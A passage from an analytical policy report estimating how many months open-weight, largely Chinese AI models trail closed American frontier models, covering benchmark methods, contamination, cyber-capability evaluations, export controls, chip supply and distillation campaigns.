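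Measured in time, the lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. Lags measured on the day of release are therefore lower than averages over time.

Both measures look backward, but people who want an adaptation buffer need to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. In July, scaling01 (2026) tried to forecast this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The essay converts Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview to a score of 161 on the ECI scale, then extends the trend of Chinese models until it reaches that score. The trend for China as a whole reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The trends for the two fastest Chinese companies reach it about nine months after the announcement.

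Progress seems to have been faster than forecast, at least on another index. Raschka's dates imply that Claude Fable 5.1 became the first public closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on September 1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must outscore the original Fable 5. Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, with an ECI of 160. An open model therefore passed that level less than seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement and less than five months after Fable 5's public release. The forecast could still prove right on the ECI, where Chinese models have tended to look weaker.

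### The main estimates

Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), both use item response theory, a statistical method from school exams. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), so it succeeds half the time when θ equals δ. The method can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

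Epoch AI has estimated the lag twice. In October 2025 it averaged how long open models had taken to match each score reached by a closed model, going back to January 2023. In May 2026 it took the best open model on each day of the year and looked for the most recent day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. This rule is generous to open models, since requiring them to have the higher score would raise the lag from four months to six.

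Two other series use indexes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the June 2026 version of the firm's Intelligence Index to models of all release dates. Raschka used the firm's Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. Another 2026 analysis set thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks. It counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one.

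Hacking ability matters most to defenders, and testers have measured it separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and some long simulated attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the result from a hacking version of Epoch's index. It also lists a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind.

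| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, many benchmarks, 2023–2025 | About 3 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, many benchmarks, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open and closed models | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
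| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Best open model and closed models, Intelligence Index | 3.4 (2.2 to 9.8 since late 2024) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Best open model and closed models, Progress Index | 3.1 |

### Five lags for one model

These estimates cover different dates and models, but testers also disagree about a single model, GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published its weights on June 16, 2026. The table shows which closed model GLM-5.2 matched on each test and how old that closed model was.

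| Test | Closed model matched | Its release date | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account of its coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | April 16 and May 28, 2026 | 0.6 to 2 |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 3.4 |
| Hacking, in separate American tests and short British ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 4.3 |
| CAISI's tests of all skills | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 6.1 |
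| Long simulated attacks in Britain | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 6.7 |

Much of the difference comes from contamination. A developer can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, or on very similar tasks. The model then scores better on that benchmark than on new work of the same kind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8. That test is also nearly saturated. All five models in the comparison scored between 90% and 96%, so it can hardly show a gap even if one exists.

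DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in April, shows how much the measured lag can depend on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, found V4 level with the eight-month-old GPT-5. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that comparison, had more than 12 times V4's odds of solving a typical task. DeepSeek's own technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, put V4 about three to six months behind the best models.

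The 17-benchmark analysis found the same pattern across many models, with lags nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Some of that difference may be an artifact. Researchers who want to keep a private test secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. Closed developers may also have seen parts of some private tests, which would make their models look stronger. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its setup to them. But CAISI ran V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for errors, and still found long lags. Private tests probably measure performance on unfamiliar work more accurately than public ones.

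The measured lag also depends on what an index includes. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, overturning the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The scaling01 essay calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for the same model on the Intelligence Index, but agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of that index. On a preliminary ECI score, which includes advanced mathematics, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

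Hacking tests weakened the claim of parity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's code engine. The most capable models gained full control of the program on 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 on none. A defender who relied on the general index would have prepared too early for open-weight models with this ability, which is less harmful than preparing too late.

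### Models that outsiders cannot test

Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that their figures may understate the gap, because they leave out models that have been trained but not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. If Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, the public waited another 114 days for Fable 5.

A follower also takes time between training and release, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag. Suppose Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for 114 days and Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30 before publishing its weights. Counted from the end of training, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release would be 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days, more than twice the published 64 days. According to a guess in the scaling01 essay, more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

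Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays before release are nothing new, so they do not explain why open models now catch up sooner. That is a fair reply for the trend up to the summer of 2026, but it is less reassuring after the November reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping much stronger models unreleased. If companies start to withhold their best models for good, the lag behind released models could fall to zero while the lag behind the companies' best models grew.

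### Whether the lag is shrinking

How fast the lag appears to shrink depends on where the series starts. On yaroslavvb's chart, the gap is widest at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and falls to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The 17-benchmark analysis finds the smallest gap a month after V3, in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and a growing one since then. R1 could work through a problem step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1-preview had done four months earlier. V3 was the last leading open model without that ability. The 2026 Intelligence Index uses hard tests on which earlier models score poorly, so its rankings of the oldest models are noisy.

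Raschka's figures for the lag on release day show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months to four, but the second estimate is well within the first's margin of error, and the two used different methods. According to Epoch AI, open models briefly caught up when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell behind again when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

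AISI offers the best evidence that open models are catching up in an area where it matters, hacking. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, their hacking skills lagged by six to ten months, and by mid-2026 the lag was four to seven months. AISI ran both sets of tests, which avoids many of the problems of comparing indexes. But it cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the sudden jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months suggests that the lag had not kept falling.

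Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a leap by a closed developer, and measure how long open models took to match it. In the first era, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, which began with o1, they took 8.5 months. In the third, they matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 in six. The claim that the time halves with each era is loose, since six months is 71% of 8.5, and three eras chosen in hindsight are weak evidence of a trend. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

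Their measure is still useful because it shows how long a new kind of ability stays exclusive to closed models. That period seems to have shortened since 2023, while the lag behind the newest closed model has moved up and down because closed developers keep making new leaps. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, calls this "perpetual catch-up".

Extending a trend line to the day of parity has worked badly. Dborin's *Prediction* used a chart of the lag on the Intelligence Index to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date. Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the index itself, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had been six points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights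 model launches* (2026), and three in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Kimi K3 with Fable 5. Changes to the index may account for some of the difference between July and December, but the chart showed no sign of a reversal.

### After outsiders get access

A government or company that sets a margin decides what outsiders receive on the first day. Outsiders then improve on what they received, and several of their methods need no further permission.

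The computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10^25 operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with roughly 6.6 × 10^25, though it marks the second figure as speculative. CAISI judged the two models similar in ability. If the estimates are right, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. Restricting outsiders to older chips therefore holds them back from a given ability for less time than the age of the chips suggests, because they can run newer training methods on those chips.

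Using models also gets cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro $0.28. These comparisons somewhat overstate the open models' price advantage, because they set new models against an older flagship. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found V4 between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

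Lower prices shorten the lag for people who could not afford frontier models when they were new. The lag is longer than the headline figures for someone with only a home computer, which can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A group with a server can therefore use a dangerous ability months before an individual can, and a policy that counts only the best open-weight models measures the lag only for well-equipped attackers.

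People can also improve weights after the developer publishes them. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and by May 2025 had turned the same base model into an updated R1. Epoch AI scored the base model at 133 and the updated R1 at 142. That nine-point gain was slightly larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about a fifth more training computation than V3. DeepSeek did this work itself, but once a company has published a base model, others can do the same without its permission.

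Some improvements need no training. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai when it gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Repeated attempts also help. Kimi K3 completed one of ten runs of "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. If its chance of success is one in ten, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The simulation has no defenders who might notice failed attempts, so a real attacker could not retry as freely. But if the attacker has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot stop the retries as it could through an API.

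A margin that looks safe on release day may not stay safe. A company that publishes weights has to guess in advance how far other people will improve them. Testers who report one average score underestimate what determined users will get from a model.

Outsiders mainly make up for worse chips by using more of them. By one estimate, 3,000 H800s could do the work of 1,000 H100s. This works as long as the buyer can get enough chips, but it works less well as the difference in quality grows, because each additional chip has to exchange data with the others and the connections start to limit the whole cluster.

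Buyers also get restricted chips through smugglers, front companies or intermediaries in third countries. These chips have an outsized effect because China starts from a small base. If its total compute is between a ninth and a twelfth of America's, as Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate, diverted chips worth 1% of American compute would raise China's total by 9 to 12%. Licensing records cannot show how many chips are diverted. H200 server prices in mainland China tripled within a year, which suggests that illegal supply fell well short of demand in 2026, though prices could also have risen because demand grew faster than smuggling.

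### A short lag in models and a long one in chips

Unlike the Chinese model developers, Huawei has not been catching up. In testimony, the former US official David Feith put Nvidia five to eight times ahead of Huawei in performance and said the gap was growing, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimates.

If a follower is *L* months behind and the frontier's performance doubles every *d* months, the follower is weaker by a factor of 2^(L/d). If Huawei stays three and a half years behind Nvidia, Epoch AI's sevenfold performance gap for 2026 implies that Nvidia's performance doubles every 15 months, and its 17.5-fold gap for 2027 implies a doubling every ten months. Huawei's chips would then be falling further behind in performance because Nvidia was speeding up.

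The same formula helps explain why the lag in models can stay short. Rearranged, it gives the lag as *d* times the base-two logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of the leader's advantage adds only one doubling time to the lag. Suppose effective compute, meaning processing power times the efficiency of training methods, doubles every four months for everyone. A developer with an eighth of the leader's compute would then be 12 months behind, and one with a sixteenth would be 16 months behind.

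Under the same assumption, China's overall compute disadvantage of 9 to 12 times would put its models 13 to 14 months behind. The measured lags are mostly between three and eight months, so something besides compute is helping Chinese developers. A follower knows which methods worked and does not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. It can also train on a stronger model's outputs, and it can put a larger share of its chips into one training run, while American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. The true lag may also be longer than the measured one if American companies hold back their best models. None of these advantages helps a chipmaker much. Huawei can read about Nvidia's designs, but it also needs factories that can make such chips, and export controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can produce.

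A country with a tenth of another's compute can also run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally demanding model. The scaling01 essay makes this point about a race between the United States and China, where the number and speed of copies would matter as well as their quality. Test scores do not reflect the number of copies, so they make China look closer to parity than it would be in such a race.

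The chip gap limits China more than it limits people elsewhere who use China's open weights. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone with better hardware can run the model on it. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, and the US government still applies a presumption of denial to B200 sales to China.

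## Whether a lag slows catch-up

Chinese models trail American ones by months and Chinese chips trail by years, but the size of these lags doesn't show how much American policy contributed to them. That depends on what would have happened under a different policy, and the debate conflates two questions about this. The first is how much faster Chinese developers would have improved with better American technology. The second is how much less China would have invested in its own chips and methods if it could have kept buying American ones. Withholding technology slows catch-up if the lost access holds China back more than the extra investment helps it, and speeds catch-up if the reverse is true.

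Controls could hold China back for several years and help it afterwards, and both effects can be large. A laboratory can use a new chip within weeks, while a chipmaker needs years to build a factory and learn to run it. Most of the evidence so far comes from the early years.

Selling older chips is a compromise between full access and refusal. The seller gives the follower part of the benefit of full access and hopes the follower will invest less in substitutes. If the follower doesn't, the seller has helped it catch up and gained only the revenue.

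### What DeepSeek showed

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, some commentators concluded that export controls were futile. But according to the Institute for Progress, DeepSeek had trained R1 and the earlier V3 largely on Nvidia's H800 and H20, both of which Nvidia sold legally. The H800 was an H100 with slower connections to other chips, and was on sale in China for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it in October 2023. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a think tank that favors the controls, instead attributes DeepSeek's flagship models to older A100-era chips or rentals abroad. In both accounts, DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips.

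R1 is therefore poor evidence of what a developer can do without American chips, but better evidence about small margins. Washington allowed China to buy the H800 because it was somewhat worse than the best chips, and a talented team used it to reproduce a new American method in about four months. Nobody knows how long the same team would have taken with H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. This doesn't show that compute matters little, because DeepSeek was repeating something OpenAI had already shown to be possible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) concedes that scarcity forced DeepSeek to look for tricks, but argues that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off with 90% less computing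 power. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can use them on far more chips.

The foundation also argued that the controls had not had time to work, and predicted that the American lead would grow as Nvidia's chips improved while the export limit stayed fixed. So far the lead in hardware has grown as predicted, but the lag in models has shown no steady trend since early 2025.

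That failure does not refute the argument, because Chinese developers kept getting advanced American chips in other ways. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 Blackwell B200s in Malaysia through another company. The record since 2022 shows the effects of a control with large gaps, and a tighter control might have had larger effects.

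### Compute as the main constraint

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also said that limited access to advanced chips is their major constraint. These executives answer to a government that promotes domestic chips, so they gain little by saying publicly that they need foreign ones. But a shortage is also a convenient excuse for being behind. American developers want more chips too, so these complaints show that more compute would help, but not how much.

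Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) helps explain how a compute shortage slows a follower. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those two used much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying others had not removed the need for experiments to find out what works. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months of training to use it, while the rival moved further ahead.

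The lag formula used earlier can roughly estimate the gain from access. If effective compute doubles every four months, a developer that doubles its chips moves four months closer to the frontier. A country that got a third of its compute from smugglers would fall 2.3 months further behind if it lost that supply (four months times the base-two logarithm of 1.5). These figures are probably too high, since the same assumption implies that China is 13 to 14 months behind, while testers mostly measure a lag of three to eight months.

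Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too. We would expect this pattern if compute determined the capability gap, but both gaps could have stayed roughly constant for many other reasons. Epoch also has good figures only for training compute, not for the companies' total budgets.

### Losing chips abroad

Moonshot has the most specific forecast. It usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026), a German news report, cites The Information as reporting that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3.

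The rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply American chips to a foreign data center that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than roughly 750 H100s, or 330 B200s. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are about 109 times that limit.

A longer interval between releases lengthens the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose that every major Moonshot model arrives three months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3 did, and that the lag then grows by a month each month until the next release. On a six-month schedule, the lag runs from three months to nine and averages six. On a 12-month schedule, it runs from three months to 15 and averages nine. If losing overseas chips moved Moonshot from the first schedule to the second, its average lag would grow by three months. The lag of the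 best available Chinese model would grow by less, because other companies release models in between, unless the rule slows them as well.

This is a forecast by unnamed insiders, so it is not yet evidence of what the rule does, but it has a clear mechanism and can be checked. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so the usual schedule would put K4 in January 2027, while the forecast puts it around the middle of that year. A late K4 would not by itself prove that the rule caused the delay, because American companies were making distillation harder at the same time.

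Moonshot may also find ways around the rule. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports experts' warnings that users can split a large job across many small rentals. If a developer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, regulators would have to set the threshold ten times lower to catch it. Developers who cannot rent may turn to smugglers.

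### How many chips Huawei makes

The case for substitution rests largely on Huawei. Estimates of its 2025 output of advanced AI chips range from 200,000 to 800,000. For 2026, Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

The estimates for 2025 and 2026 overlap when both are counted in Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The B200, an earlier Blackwell, has three times the processing power of a 910C, so Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equal to at least 190,000 to 480,000 of its 910Cs. Neither set of figures shows rapid growth.

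Some of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. Through shell companies, Huawei obtained more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, from Taiwan's TSMC, in breach of American rules. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's stockpile of dies was enough for about one million 910C chips. Huawei also stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after plans to restrict it leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024. Chips assembled from these parts add to China's compute, but they don't show how well Chinese factories can replace the imports.

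While Huawei's output is this low, American chip sales mainly add compute for Chinese laboratories and take little business from Huawei. Over the longer term, unmet demand gives Huawei a reason to build factories, but its output for 2025 and 2026 cannot yet show this effect because it reflects investments made years earlier.

### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from May 2025, claims that export controls spurred China to develop its own chip industry. In 2019 TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in Taiwan. After the United States restricted Huawei, the company moved production to mainland China. It had the slightly better 910B by 2022 and was about to release the 910C at the time of the report. ITIF also points to a 344 billion yuan Chinese government fund for chipmaking, created in 2024, and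 to a goal of at least 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by the end of the decade.

Huawei's Ascend chips are weaker evidence than they seem for ITIF's argument that lost American sales strengthen Chinese rivals. In October 2024 researchers found a die made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, and the House committee says that TSMC had made nearly three million of them for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. Part of the progress that ITIF credits to Chinese factories therefore came from Taiwan. The Ascend's history also involves two different controls. Huawei gained customers when Nvidia was barred from China, but being barred from TSMC made its own chips harder to produce, so only the control on Nvidia supports ITIF's argument.

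China's state funds allow a rough test. The country created one of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of 204 billion in 2019, both before the first controls on AI chips in October 2022. The 2024 fund was 344 billion yuan, about 45 billion yuan ($6 billion), or 15%, more than it would have been if funds had kept growing at the same rate from one to the next. The extra money fits ITIF's claim, but with three funds the difference could easily be chance, and restrictions on Huawei may have increased the earlier funds. The national funds also leave out spending by provinces and cities. Chris Miller of Tufts University, whom ITIF cites, suggests that China as a whole has spent about as much as the American CHIPS Act almost every year since 2014.

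FDD replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, citing the 2014 fund and the *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American restrictions. This evidence shows that the controls did not create the drive for self-reliance, but it does not settle ITIF's claim that they accelerated it.

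The best evidence that restricting access slows catch-up comes from chipmaking machines. Since 2019 the Dutch government, at Washington's request, has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, and China still cannot make 5-nanometer chips at scale. ASML's less advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines faced no such countrywide ban. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, and Chinese factories used the machines to make 7-nanometer chips. Because ASML makes both kinds, it is reasonable to think it would have sold China EUV machines too if allowed. Some of the increase in DUV sales was probably caused by the controls themselves, as Chinese buyers stockpiled machines in case the rules tightened.

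This supports controls on tools that only one company makes and the buyer cannot copy. It doesn't show that a limited lag works, since China got no EUV machines at all. Before 2002, a looser margin on chipmaking tools failed because other countries sold what the United States withheld. ITIF accepts the EUV ban but opposes broad limits on chips, because it considers chipmaking tools easier to control than the chips themselves.

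### Beijing's buying rules

The argument for selling older chips also assumes that Chinese companies decide what to buy. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also purchases a minimum quantity of Chinese ones, set by a 70:30 ratio. Under such a rule, a company that wants more Nvidia chips must also order more from Huawei or its Chinese competitors. A sale would then raise demand for Chinese substitutes, while American supporters expect it to reduce that demand.

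Tang and Tran concluded that the H200 decision eased China's short-term shortage of compute but did not appear to change its drive for a domestic industry. They described the imports as a possible "temporary bridge" while Chinese capacity grows. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Tang and Tran wrote in February, before any H200 had arrived, so they could observe only Beijing's response to the offer. In July, Beijing followed the same policy when it instructed companies to use H200s for training and prefer domestic processors for running models.

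Beijing's behavior shows that resumed sales did not lead it to hold back. It doesn't show that the original controls had no effect, because removing a control may not undo its consequences. A government whose supply has been cut off once, as China's was with the H20, has reason to keep building its own supply, whatever it is offered later. ITIF could thus be right that controls accelerated substitution and still be wrong that sales would now slow it. According to Tang and Tran, the monitoring conditions attached to American sales give Beijing a further reason to rely on compute it controls.

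### The distillation campaigns

For models, the disputed form of access is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models without permission, and Anthropic does not sell access in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign between April and June.

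| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens, if each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The range per exchange comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, points out that the counts are Anthropic's own and that nobody outside the company has verified them.

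Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that on April 22 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of entities responsible for distillation campaigns and authorize sanctions against them. A day later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised in a memo to work with American companies to identify such campaigns. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argued that the memo needed further measures on accountability and on the link between distillation and chip access.

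In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that named six firms, including Alibaba and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common practice, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

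### What distillation contributes

The companies and officials have good evidence that Chinese developers collected the answers, but they have published far less about how much the answers helped. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend on extraction "in significant part", but it sells the models being extracted from and has long supported export controls. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). SCSP acknowledges that no one can use benchmark scores to separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's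 *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

Small-scale experiments can isolate the effect. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares different ways of training the same small open model, which has three billion parameters. On school-level word problems, the model scored 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training on the written-out reasoning of commercial models. It gained much less on competition mathematics, rising from 11% to between 12 and 16%. Only the training data differed, so this is evidence that the written-out reasoning caused the gains. But GLM-5.5, the model Z.ai was working on in November, was to have about a thousand times as many parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size.

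Epoch AI estimated that distillation might let a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, though it called the evidence patchy. The savings were far larger on single benchmarks, and they shrank as the student model got smaller. Epoch AI tentatively guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

If the saving is fourfold, it is worth eight months at one doubling every four months. Compute alone predicts a lag of 13 to 14 months, so the saving would cut it to five or six, well within the range that testers measure. This match proves little, because a different guess about the saving, or about how much followers learn from published research, would fit just as well.

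Lambert is more skeptical. He thinks the volumes taken by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but would not call them a crucial factor. He considers DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible, which may be slightly too dismissive. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, and DeepSeek may have collected nearly that many. More broadly, Lambert argues that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error, so another company's answers cannot replace the compute this takes.

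Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that frontier outputs give a model a good start in reasoning but disputes that Chinese laboratories would slow down massively without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent developers, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

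Z.ai, an independent developer, is the nearest thing to a test of these predictions. It missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. This is better evidence than a count of exchanges, because the safeguards improved and a delay followed. But it is one source on one model, and GLM-5.5 was to be four times the size of Z.ai's existing model, which could delay any company.

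Z.ai released GLM-5.4 with a new design that it says lets a model of 750 billion parameters match models of two to three trillion. If that is right, scarcity may have encouraged Z.ai to find a substitute, as it did DeepSeek. Access can instead discourage innovation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Qwen model partly on answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. The argument for selling China older chips is similar. There is little sign so far that distillation has had this effect, since Chinese laboratories continue to publish new methods.

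### Whether an older model would teach as well

A developer could offer everyone an older model through its API and reserve its strongest for vetted users. Whether that would slow distillation depends on how much better the strongest model is as a teacher than the older one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the new model to be more useful, but it may have been wrong.

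In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert doubts that the strongest model is usually the best teacher. Open research projects have had trouble updating their methods to use the strongest models, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have been a teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. If he is right, an older model would work about as well for a follower for most purposes, and so might an open-weight model, which no API policy can withhold.

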